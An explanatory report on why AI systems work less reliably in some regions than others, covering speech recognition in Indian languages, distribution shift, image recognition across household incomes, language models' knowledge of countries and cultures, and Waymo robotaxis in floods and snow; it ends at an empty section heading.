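# Regional inequity in where AI systems work reliably

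## What it means for an AI system to be reliable in one place and not in another

An AI system is reliable in a place if the people there can count on its output being correct when they need it. Reliability can vary a great deal within one country. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir et al., 2026) found that speech recognition software transcribes about 4 words in 100 incorrectly in Nainital, in northern India, and about 44 in 100 in Mannarakkat, in the south. The usual explanation is that developers train and test their systems on data from a limited number of mostly wealthy, well-equipped places, and that good results there are weak evidence of good results elsewhere. This explanation often holds, but some systems have failed in rich cities and others have worked reliably in poor clinics.

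### Wrong output, no output, no service

A system can be unreliable in a place in three ways: it can give wrong outputs there, it can decline to answer, or its owner may not offer it there.

Wrong outputs are the hardest to notice. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a model that a group affiliated with the University of Oxford trained on records from British emergency departments to sort patients with suspected COVID-19. Its performance dropped sharply on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, where the patients and their illnesses were different. The report compares such a model with a tractor built for thousand-acre fields. The tractor is obviously unsuited to a one-acre plot of cassava, but a model in the wrong setting still produces answers that look just as expert as before.

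Declining to read an image is safer than misreading it, but someone still has to deal with the patient. An eye-screening tool from Google Health rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took in Thai clinics. Specialists call an image ungradable when the system declines to read it because its quality is too low. Leaving these refusals out of accuracy figures also makes the figures misleading. Suppose a clinic submits one image from each of 100 patients, and the system refuses 20 and reads 76 of the other 80 correctly. Its developer can report 95% accuracy, even though only 76 of the 100 patients got a correct reading.

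An AI system has no measured errors in places it doesn't serve. Amazon's transcription product does not support Maithili, a language of north Bihar, so the results of Bhogale and colleagues show a dash in place of Amazon's error rate for that language. Self-driving cars are similarly limited by their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which a system is designed to operate. The operator's safety record does not cover towns outside that domain.

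### Distribution shift

A mismatch between a system and a place is called distribution shift, which means that the data the system receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes this as p_train ≠ p_test, where p is the probability of each kind of example. The shift can take three forms, which can be described using x for an input, such as a photograph or a patient's blood pressure, and y for the correct answer.

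The inputs, p(x), can change while the probability of an answer given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Dust on a lens, a dim examination room and an unfamiliar accent are changes of the same kind, and they can occur in rich countries as well as poor ones. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three collections of intensive-care records, from Switzerland and the United States, two at a time. In each comparison, between 18 and 29 of the 48 measurements taken repeatedly during a patient's stay showed statistically significant differences. With this many patients, even small differences pass a statistical test, so the count is better evidence of how common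 such shifts are than of how much they matter.

The frequency of the outcome, p(y), can change instead, while the appearance of each condition, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a disease may look the same on an X-ray everywhere but be ten times rarer in one district than in another. A larger share of the alarms in the low-disease district will then be false, even if the software reads films equally well in both. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that differences in disease rates particularly disrupt a model's calibration, which is the match between predicted and actual risk (of the patients given a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to be ill). This is easy to correct in simple models if someone knows the local rate. The paper adds the complication that places really differ in how common each *cause* of a disease is.

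The form of shift that is hardest to repair is a change in what an input means. A high fever suggests influenza in Oslo and may well suggest malaria in northern Uganda. Someone in California labelling a photograph of a blackened pot on three stones around a fire would call it a campsite, but in many villages this is the kitchen stove. Here p(y|x) differs between places, so a model that has learned the Californian label well will mislabel the stove. Milder versions occur within a single category. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) found that brooms made up a much larger share of "cleaning equipment" in one set of places than in another.

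Real places tend to differ in all these respects at once. In *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) tried to separate them for photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They divided the differences between American and Asian images into context (what is in the background), design (what the object itself looks like) and how often each category appears. For example, baseball stadiums are common in one collection and monasteries in the other. A model trained on American photographs correctly named 56% of American scenes and 36% of Asian ones. Evening out the category frequencies reduced the gap from 20 percentage points to 13, so roughly a third of it came from what people photograph most and the rest presumably from how things look.

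In the reverse test, a model trained on Asian photographs scored 50% on Asian scenes and 21% on American ones, a larger drop than that of the model trained on American photographs. The two drops are not strictly comparable, because the labels on the Asian training images came mostly from users' tags on a photo-sharing site and were noisier. The model was also small by today's standards. Still, the result counts against the view that poor places are intrinsically difficult for AI systems. A system works best on the kind of data it was trained on, and American data happened to be more plentiful.

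### Failures outside the model

A model can suit a place well and still be useless there if the power is off. The World Bank calls the things an AI application needs wherever it runs "deployment complements". They include electricity, a connection, people who know how to use the application, and clear rules. In low-income countries, less than half the population has electricity and about a quarter has internet access. Worldwide, 3.4 billion people lack mobile internet, but about 3.1 billion of them live within reach of a signal and stay offline because of cost and other obstacles. Building more masts would therefore reach only the remaining 300 million. Many state electricity utilities must sell power to rural households below the market price, so they lose money on every unit and ration the supply.

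Other needs depend on the task. Driving software may need painted lane markings, and eye screening requires a decent camera and a nurse who can recognise a bad recommendation. It is not always clear whether a failure is due to the model or its surroundings. The World Bank counts the poor lighting in the Thai clinics as a missing complement, but it could equally be called a change in the inputs. The label matters because it suggests whether the clinic should pay for a lamp or the developer should pay to retrain the model on darker photographs.

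### How to measure reliability

The standard measure for speech is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the clinic in the next village opens at eight tomorrow" and the software produces "the clinic in next village opens at late tomorrow morning", it has dropped one of the ten words, replaced another and added a new one, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. All three errors count the same, although only the change from "eight" to "late" would make a patient miss the appointment. Bhogale and colleagues mention 20% as a common upper limit for practical use. The rate can exceed 100% because software can add any number of words that nobody spoke. One OpenAI transcription model reached 296% on Gujarati.

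Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a medical test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If software flags 90 of 100 people with tuberculosis and clears 80 of 100 people without it, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. Most such software produces a score, and a person has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold flags more people who have the condition, but also more people who don't.

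The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on choosing a cutoff score. It is the chance that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two sick patients score 80 and 55, and three healthy ones score 60, 30 and 20. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the sick patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

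The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay the same when a system fails. Suppose an older scanner at a second hospital lowers every score by 20 points. The order of the patients is the same and the AUC is still 0.83. But with the threshold at 50, the first hospital flags both of its sick patients, while the second flags one and sends the other home. This is a strong reason for local validation, testing a system on data from the place where it will be used.

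Averages also hide failures. Suppose people use a service 9,500 times in cities, where it is right 96% of the time, and 500 times in a hill district, where it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is still 93.7%. Raising accuracy in the hill district from 50% to 90% would add 200 correct outputs, but so would raising it in the cities from 96% to about 98%, so a developer who tracks only the average has no reason to prioritize the hill district.

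Developers publish little that would expose such gaps. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) graded 186 reports that developers released with their models on seven topics, including unequal performance across groups. Grades ran from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). From the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, the quarterly average for unequal performance never rose above 1, the grade for a vague mention without results. Across all seven topics, outside evaluators scored 2.64 and developers 0.77, though part of the difference arises because the study searched specifically for outside evaluations of these topics. Outside evaluators also focus mostly on American models, followed by Chinese ones, so a model built for a smaller market may not be evaluated on these topics at all.

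### Where models, data and trials come from

The World Bank has measured where AI models originate and which languages dominate the available training material. In medicine, Rokach's *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, through April 2026.

| What was counted | Largest shares | Source |
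|---|---|---|
| All AI models, May 2026 | United States 50.0%, China 24.0%, United Kingdom 5.2% | World Bank |
| Frontier models (among the ten largest by computing power at release) | United States 71.3%, United Kingdom 7.0%, China 4.7% | World Bank |
| Web addresses, by language, 2026 | English 42.6%, Russian 6.2%, German 5.8% | World Bank |
| Training datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, 2026 | English 61.1%, French 13.9%, Chinese 5.4% | World Bank |
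| Registered clinical AI studies, to April 2026 | Western Europe 33%, North America 27%, East Asia 21% | Rokach |

About 19% of the world's people speak English, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), and English's share of web addresses is more than double that. The imbalance is smaller for video. An estimated 21% of YouTube videos are in English and 7.6% are in Hindi, which matches Hindi's share of speakers.

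In the trial registry, Africa accounts for 2.2% of studies, South America for 1.5%, and South Asia, including India, for 1.0%. The true figures for Asia are probably higher, since India and China have their own national registries. Of the 8,532 studies, 3,259 only check an algorithm against existing records, so even the well-covered regions have less evidence from actual care than the total suggests.

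These figures describe where people build and test systems. A shortage of trials in Africa means that few people have checked whether medical AI works there, which does not prove that it fails. A developer's home country also does not determine where its systems will be most reliable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an American model, had the lowest error rate of all the systems that Bhogale and colleagues tested on Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi.

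### Region, income, climate and language

"Region" is often shorthand for several overlapping but distinct causes. Income determines what equipment a clinic has and how often a town repaints its roads. Climate is largely independent of income: snow covers lane markings in Minneapolis, and heavy rain floods streets in San Antonio as well as in Jakarta. Language follows a different pattern from both. A low-resource language has little text or recorded speech available for training, and this depends little on how many people speak it. Swedish and Catalan have ample training data, while Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria, does not.

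The Indian speech data allow a rough comparison of the effects of language and income. Error rates differed enormously between languages but only slightly between income groups. Higher-income speakers fared a little worse, possibly because they mix more English into their sentences. Every contributor recorded through an online platform, so the poorest Indians are probably missing, and the comparison covers only people who could take part. Reducing errors for those people would require more recordings in Maithili and Bhojpuri, and better phones would not be a substitute.

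Access is separate from reliability, and the two can move in opposite directions. About 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 27% in low-income ones, and a chatbot's accuracy makes no difference to people who are offline. Yet according to the World Bank, more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. People in those countries already have access, and as more of them rely on ChatGPT, any weakness in its knowledge of their languages and surroundings affects more people.

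## Image and language models: what they recognise and know of poorer countries

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

An image-recognition system takes a photograph and returns labels for what is in it, such as "sink" or "bottle". In February 2019, DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook tested six such systems, including the commercial services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, for *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, with an estimate of each family's monthly consumption in dollars adjusted for local prices. Human annotators judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the item. On average, the systems were about 10% less accurate in homes living on under $50 a month than in homes on more than $3,500. The gap between countries was larger, with accuracy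 in Somalia and Burkina Faso 15 to 20 percentage points lower than in the United States.

Soap takes different forms in different homes. In a British home on $1,890 a month, it was in a dispenser by the sink. Only IBM's system gave the label "soap dispenser", but most of the others named something found in a bathroom. A Nepali family on $288 a month used solid soap, which all six systems labelled as food, including cheese, bread and a burger. DeVries and colleagues mention aids for visually impaired people as one use of this software, and labelling soap as cheese is more hazardous for those users than labelling it as a sink.

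The training data partly explain the gap. Three popular photo collections contained very few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Their builders had also gathered pictures by searching the web for lists of English nouns. The same searches in Hindi bring up visibly different pictures, so searching in English for "wedding" or "spices" finds mainly one kind of each.

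The services in this test are long out of date, but researchers still use Dollar Street, whose labels often record what an object is for. A "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps food cool, and a system that correctly calls it a pot gets no credit. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by giving each photograph two further labels, so that a straw mat filed under "bed" is also labelled an "object used for sleeping" and a "straw mat". Part of the measured gap therefore comes from differences in naming. These matter little for an app that describes a room, where "mat" is a good answer, but software that is supposed to find where people sleep has to identify the mat as a bed.

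Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, repeated the income comparison with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text and is built into many other systems. If Dollar Street has N photographs labelled as toilet paper, they took the N photographs that CLIP scored highest for "toilet paper" and counted how many had that label. CLIP found 86.5% of the toilet-paper photographs from the richest quarter of the collection and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Many of the photographs from the poorest quarter show leaves, grass, newspaper or water, and Nwatu and colleagues say that nobody should expect CLIP to match these to "toilet paper". Toilet paper is the extreme case, but 137 of the 199 topics with photographs from all four income groups showed a similar pattern. CLIP's average scores rose from the poorest quarter to the second-richest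 and then levelled off.

Some of CLIP's successes with photographs from poor homes also come from matching only one word of the topic. For example, it gave a fairly high score to a photograph on the topic "get water" because a lake or puddle was visible. The model can give such a photograph a good score without recognising that someone is fetching water.

Income and country are hard to separate in these data, because seven of the ten countries where CLIP did worst are low-income countries in Africa. Still, Nwatu and colleagues report lower performance for poorer households across various countries, and DeVries and colleagues concluded that income matters in itself as well as through geography. Dollar Street's creators had also noticed that the contents of homes seem to differ more by income than by country. Buying training photographs of better-off apartments in central Lagos may therefore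 do little to help a model recognise what is in most Nigerian kitchens.

### Better models and wider gaps

Image recognition has improved less on household photographs from around the world than on the field's standard tests. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 vision models, from older networks to the largest versions of CLIP. The field usually measures progress with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and with offshoots that test the same categories on, for example, sketches or objects in odd poses. Across the range of models, accuracy rose by 63 percentage points on the offshoots. It rose by 34 points on GeoDE, a newer worldwide collection of household photographs, and by only 19 on Dollar Street. For each point gained on ImageNet itself, accuracy rose up to 2.5 times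 as much on the offshoots as on the worldwide photographs.

Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose, but it rose almost twice as fast for European photographs as for African ones. Suppose a weak model recognises 20% of European items and 15% of African ones. A better model adds 24 points in Europe and 12 in Africa, reaching 44% and 27%. With equal numbers of photographs from each continent, average accuracy roughly doubles, from 17.5% to 35.5%. African users in this example have better software than before, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 17.

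The evidence that the gap between Europe and Africa failed to shrink as models improved is much stronger than the evidence that it tripled. Richards and colleagues report that it more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, but that figure holds only for Dollar Street. The starting point also exaggerates the increase, because a model that recognises almost nothing cannot have a large gap. ResNets, a family of older networks, averaged a gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. On GeoDE the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and a better ImageNet score did not predict a smaller gap.

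Larger models and hundreds of millions of extra training images did not reduce the gap either, although the results were too noisy to establish a trend. Richards and colleagues reduced the gap between regions from 17.1 points to 5.5 by training on photographs from the relevant regions. They took a model trained on ImageNet and used Dollar Street photographs to retrain only its last layer, which turns what the network has detected into a label. This is a light form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data.

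Average accuracy rose from 23% to 77% at the same time, which is too much to be explained by a shortage of African kitchens in the training data alone. The model must also have learned how Dollar Street names things. The retrained model's improvement on GeoDE is better evidence, because it had never seen those photographs and the categories are different. Accuracy there rose from 65% to 77% and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. DINOv2, a medium-sized model trained on images selected with some care, had the smallest GeoDE gap of the 98 models, at 2.5 points, though its gap on Dollar Street was still considerable. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the finding about size may not apply to the much larger systems that now handle images and text together.

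### National statistics

The simplest way to compare what language models know about different countries is to ask for facts that exist for every country. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on each of about 200 countries, including population, maternal mortality and access to electricity. It measured the error as |a − b| / max(a, b), where a is the model's answer and b is the true value. If 40% of a country's people have electricity and the model answers 50%, the error is 10/50, or 0.2.

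The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about one and a half times as high. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income. Every model's error was at least 0.1 higher in its worst region than in its best.

The World Bank publishes these numbers for rich and poor countries alike, so the facts were available on the web. Some models cited the World Bank for figures it never published, and the 650 answers that mentioned it were no more accurate than the rest. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the amount of training text about each country, but they could not confirm this. Neither a country's population nor the size of its economy predicted the errors well. Output per worker did somewhat better, with a correlation of about −0.4.

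The error measure may account for some of the gap, because a small absolute difference produces a large relative error when the numbers are very small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5, even though the model correctly gives a tiny figure. Carbon dioxide emissions were one of the statistics that contributed most to the gaps.

Moayeri and colleagues tested a Cohere model with and without retrieval, which let it look up web pages before answering. Retrieval cut the model's average error from 0.42 to 0.23 and the gap in error between country income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, about what a random grouping of countries would produce. The model did not need retraining. But retrieval worked because an international organisation had already collected the same statistics for nearly every country and put them online, which is not true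 of most things people want to know about a place.

A benchmark from June 2026 appears to show the opposite pattern. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked four models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, for national figures on AI, such as numbers of publications, patents and new laws. The models were right 35.1% of the time for Africa and 24.4% for Europe. Hung classes nearly all the other answers as "confident fabrication", so the models seem to fabricate more about Europe than about Africa.

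This study counts any number more than 10% away from the reference value as a fabrication. That includes figures a model recalls imprecisely as well as those it makes up, so the rate measures imprecision and is a poor measure of how often models invent figures. Hung also doubts, for two reasons, that the result reflects better knowledge of Africa.

A 10% margin favours small numbers. For example, a model that guesses that a country passed no AI laws in 2023 will presumably be exactly right about many countries without knowing anything about them. Hung's example, in which an answer of 40 publications would pass when the truth is 44 but 12,000 would fail when the truth is 15,000, doesn't show this, because the first answer is 9% off and the second is 20% off.

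Hung's other explanation for Africa's lead is more convincing. The hardest questions were about the computing power and size of each country's AI models, and the four models tested got 1.8% of them right. Such data exist almost exclusively for a few rich countries, so few of these questions were about poorer ones. Africa still came out ahead after Hung adjusted for the theme of each question, but questions within a theme can also differ in difficulty.

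The benchmark shows more clearly that an official who asks one of the four models about any country gets a precise-looking number with no sign of whether to trust it. Across 35,880 questions, less than 0.1% of the models' answers were some form of "I don't know", and 72% were numbers outside the margin.

### Everyday life

People also ask chatbots about things that no statistical office records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, cites a finding that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The figures come from *BLEnD*, a test by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024). They wrote 500 questions about food, sport, family, school, holidays and work, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, and put them to people from 16 countries and regions.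 Usually five people answered each question for each place, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs.

The 79% for the United States and the 12% for Ethiopia are averages over 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier and some much weaker than others. The models also answered the American questions in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic. A low score could reflect too little information about Ethiopia or poor Amharic, and the two figures alone don't show which. Scores were 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea and 21% for northern Nigeria, each in the local language. Switching to English raised the scores for places with low-resource languages and lowered them for places such as Spain and China.

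Reviewers looked at a sample of wrong answers from GPT-4, the best model in the test. Nearly half of those about Ethiopia were stereotypes. GPT-4 frequently answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question was. It also named an Azerbaijani basketball star who does not exist, and many of its answers about North Korea described South Korea.

Comparing Ghana with the United States removes most of the language problem, because people in both countries can take the test in English. For *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) wrote 525 multiple-choice questions with participants from both countries. All the models they tested leaned towards the answers Americans preferred. Naming Ghana in the question helped somewhat, but the models still did better on the American versions.

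An extended version of BLEnD separates language from place more fully. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) collected new answers for 17 more pairs of language and place and invited research teams to compete on them. The organisers also tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, without special preparation. The table gives some of its scores on short-answer questions.

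| Place | Asked in English | Asked in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 85% | 65% (Tamil) |
| United States | 80% | – |
| France | 67% | 79% (French) |
| Philippines | 61% | 64% (Tagalog) |
| Ireland | 60% | 41% (Irish) |
| Egypt | 58% | 65% (Arabic) |
| Japan | 54% | 66% (Japanese) |
| Sri Lanka | 47% | 39% (Tamil) |
| Morocco | 43% | 31% (Arabic) |
| Ethiopia | 42% | 35% (Amharic) |

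In the two Tamil rows, Singapore scores 26 points higher than Sri Lanka. For Ireland, one of the richest countries in Europe, the change of language alone lowers the score by 19 points. National income is a rough guide at best, since GPT-4.1 did better in English on the Philippines and Egypt than on Japan. A more plausible explanation is how much people have written about daily life in a place, in languages that the model handles well.

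Small differences in the table mean little, because each question had about five respondents and people agree with one another more in some places than in others. The scoring also compares words, which lowers scores in languages whose words change form a lot. When one team had people grade its Persian answers, the score was 18 points higher than the automatic one. The same problem may be lowering the Amharic scores.

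### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-4.1 scored 45 points lower on Ethiopia in Amharic than on the United States in English, compared with an average gap of 67 points for the older models. This comparison overstates the progress, because GPT-4.1 is a strong model and the older group included weak ones. A fairer starting point is GPT-4's widest gap between any two places in the original test, which was 57 points. The gap still seems to have narrowed, mainly because scores for Ethiopia rose while those for the United States were already high.

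Recent results are hard to interpret because BLEnD's answers have been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that some newer models had trained on them. In the 2026 competition, one team scored 98% on Ethiopia, in both English and Amharic, and 100% on China, but averaged 59.5% on the places with newly collected questions. High scores on the old test alone therefore don't show that the problem is solved.

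That team gave GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, retrieved passages about each region. On the new places, it averaged the same as GPT-4.1 without retrieval. In English it gained 4 to 5 points on Morocco and Sri Lanka and lost about 3 on France and Singapore. Another team found that retrieval helped with Ethiopia and Japan and sometimes hurt with Britain and the United States. Retrieval narrows the gap here too, but far less than it did for World Bank statistics, probably because there is less to find.

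Scores also depend on the format of the test. When GPT-4.1 could choose from four options, it averaged 93% on the new places and scored 85% even on Morocco. A model can often pick the right Moroccan answer from a list when it would not have produced that answer itself, as it has to when someone asks a chatbot for advice.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026) compares four frontier models' estimates of norms in different societies with survey results, and concludes that none of the four was a reliable source. The estimates made societies look more alike than they are. When the question named no society, the models' estimates were closest to those they gave for the United States. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. The surveys used convenience samples, so the benchmark is imperfect. Knowing what people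 disapprove of is also different from knowing what they eat. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the general progress of the past two years has removed the problem.

Local data helped more than size alone in several of these tests, though the comparisons seldom separated the two effects. HyperCLOVA-X, from the South Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on questions about North Korea in the original BLEnD test, and Alibaba's Qwen had the highest score on China. Larger models also tend to be trained on more text, including more from poorer countries, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data to show whether size or data made the difference. In WorldBench, larger versions of a model were more accurate than smaller ones. Size helps, but nothing here suggests that it makes up for information that nobody has written down.

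### Language support and the use of AI

If chatbots work badly in a language, its speakers have less reason to use them. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, looked for this effect in Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% in the others.

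Most of that difference has other explanations, since countries with low-resource languages also tend to be poorer and less connected. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, Misra and colleagues put the remaining gap at 2.1 percentage points, less than a fifth of the original 11.4. They describe the remaining gap as a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 points is roughly a fifth of the 10% of people in those countries who use AI.

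The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 4% to 38%, and two of the four statistical methods that Misra and colleagues tried gave intervals that include zero. They did not adjust for schooling or literacy, although low levels of either could reduce AI use and also be more common in countries with low-resource languages. They also did not measure how well AI worked in each country, so the link from poor performance to low use is a reasonable assumption that they did not test.

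Another weakness may instead make the study underestimate the effect of language. The study assigns one main language to each country, and it counts Chad, Benin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the high-resource countries, presumably because French is an official language there. Many people in those countries speak other languages at home. If weak language support keeps them from using AI, their low usage narrows the measured gap between the high-resource group and the low-resource countries. Other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger estimates.

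## Robotaxis in floods and snow

Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) struggle in bad weather, a weakness that depends more on a region's climate than on its income. In 2026 floods stopped them in San Francisco, one of the richest cities in the world. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, suspended service in several American cities because of storms, and a flood in Texas swept away one of its empty cars. Waymo's cars still crash much less often than human drivers in the places where researchers have compared them, but that comparison includes very little of such weather.

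### How bad weather affects sensors and grip

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing the echoes. If an echo arrives after 200 billionths of a second, the light has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the object is 30 metres away. Radar measures distance with radio waves instead of light.

Cameras fail in much the same conditions as eyes. Fog reduces contrast, low sun on a wet road causes glare, and drops on the lens blur the picture. A camera also doesn't measure distance directly, so the software has to infer it from the image, which is harder when the image is poor.

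Lidar measures distance precisely, but raindrops, snowflakes and fog droplets scatter its light. Some light bounces back early, as if something were just ahead, and less reaches real objects. In fog, the share of a pulse's light that remains after travelling to an object R metres away and back is about e^(−2αR), where α describes how thick the fog is. If a person can see about 100 metres, α is roughly 0.03 per metre. A car 25 metres ahead then returns about 22% as much light as it would in clear air, and a car 50 metres ahead returns about 5%. Spray from a lorry's wheels has a similar effect, and because the cloud moves with the traffic, software can misclassify it as a solid object.

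Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, much longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog with little loss. Radar easily detects a car ahead, but its coarse image makes the car's shape hard to make out. Very heavy rain weakens the signal, and wet snow caked over the sensor can block it.

A car with all three sensors can often rely on one when another fails. But the sensors can disagree, and experts cited in CBT News' *Waymo preps autonomous taxis for Northeast winter conditions* warn that comparing their data can delay a car's reactions. All three work poorly on flooded streets because the danger depends on the water's depth, and they mostly detect its surface. Still water can reflect lidar pulses away from the car, and five centimetres of muddy water can look much like fifty on camera.

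The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) explains that robotaxis locate themselves precisely enough to stay in a lane that snow has covered, while lane-keeping aids in ordinary cars tend to rely on painted lines. But robotaxis still need to recognise their surroundings. Mark Schmelzle, an engineer who works with May Mobility's autonomous vans in a suburb of Minneapolis, told the newspaper that the edges of snowbanks change through the year, unlike those of buildings. He most often takes over from the software because the van can't determine exactly where it is.

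Snow and ice also lengthen the distance a car needs to stop. After the brakes are applied, a car moving at speed v travels v²/(2μg) before it stops, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. Typical values of μ are 0.7 for dry asphalt, 0.2 for packed snow and 0.1 for ice. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car therefore needs about 13 metres on dry asphalt, 46 on packed snow and 92 on ice. To stop within 13 metres on packed snow, it would have to drive at 16 mph or less. Falling snow also shortens the distance at which the car's sensors can detect an obstacle.

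### From sensor limits to operating rules

A company turns these limits into rules about when and where its cars run, called the operational design domain. The sensors on May Mobility's vans are not rated for temperatures below 0°F (−18°C), so people drive the vans on colder days. People also drove them throughout a snowstorm on 9 December 2025, a period when the software was usually driving about 60% of the time. Leaving the domain affects these passengers very little, because someone is already sitting at the wheel.

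A Waymo car has no human driver, so the company has to keep it away from conditions it can't handle, or the car has to stop somewhere safe. Waymo can remove roads from the cars' maps, restrict driving when a forecast is bad, or suspend service in a whole city. These measures work best for conditions that arrive slowly and cover a wide area, such as extreme cold, and less well for floods, which can close one street within minutes and leave the next one dry.

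The domain can also shrink for reasons unrelated to weather. After the flood recall described below, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recorded another recall because Waymo's software might drive cars into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. Restricting where the cars go is quick and fairly dependable, but it makes the service less useful.

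### The San Antonio flood

Waymo opened its San Antonio service in late February 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the regulator NHTSA, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The report does not name the city, but The Washington Times (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and adds that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

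So the car detected the water but responded to it wrongly, which is a different failure from a camera that can't see through rain. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on "higher speed roadways" when a lane might be impassable, and left the form's field for the cause blank.

One possible explanation is that Waymo set the wrong threshold for how likely a flood must be before the car stops. Some threshold is necessary, because a car that stopped for every sheet of water would be useless in the rain. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. If the software gave that danger more weight at higher speed limits, the car would slow down and continue in the cases that Waymo describes. Waymo has not confirmed this explanation in the recall report.

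The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles that ran the relevant software and could drive without a person. Waymo's safety board decided on it four days after the flood. According to the recall report, Waymo owns all the cars and, on the day of the flood, used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when they could drive. The restrictions applied to times and places with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Every affected car had this interim remedy by the time Waymo filed the form in May. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development. The recall report's account is milder than that in CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), which states that Waymo pulled all 3,791 vehicles from service.

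The restrictions made cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not change how they would respond to one. A month later, on 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo said that this was the only car it had to recover and that the storm held up "a handful" of others. The April restrictions, which were based on predicted risk, did not keep the car out of the water, though they may not have applied if the road was a slow one.

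Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio remained closed. Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week. Service in San Antonio did not resume until 17 September, almost five months after the flood, according to *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026). By then, the cars had driven themselves around the city without customers for a few weeks. Waymo told CultureMap San Antonio that it had improved how the software detects floodwater and how cars adjust their routes, and that its weather alerts now responded faster. These updates go beyond the interim restrictions by changing the software's behaviour, but it is unclear whether they are the final remedy for the recall.

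### San Francisco in November 2026

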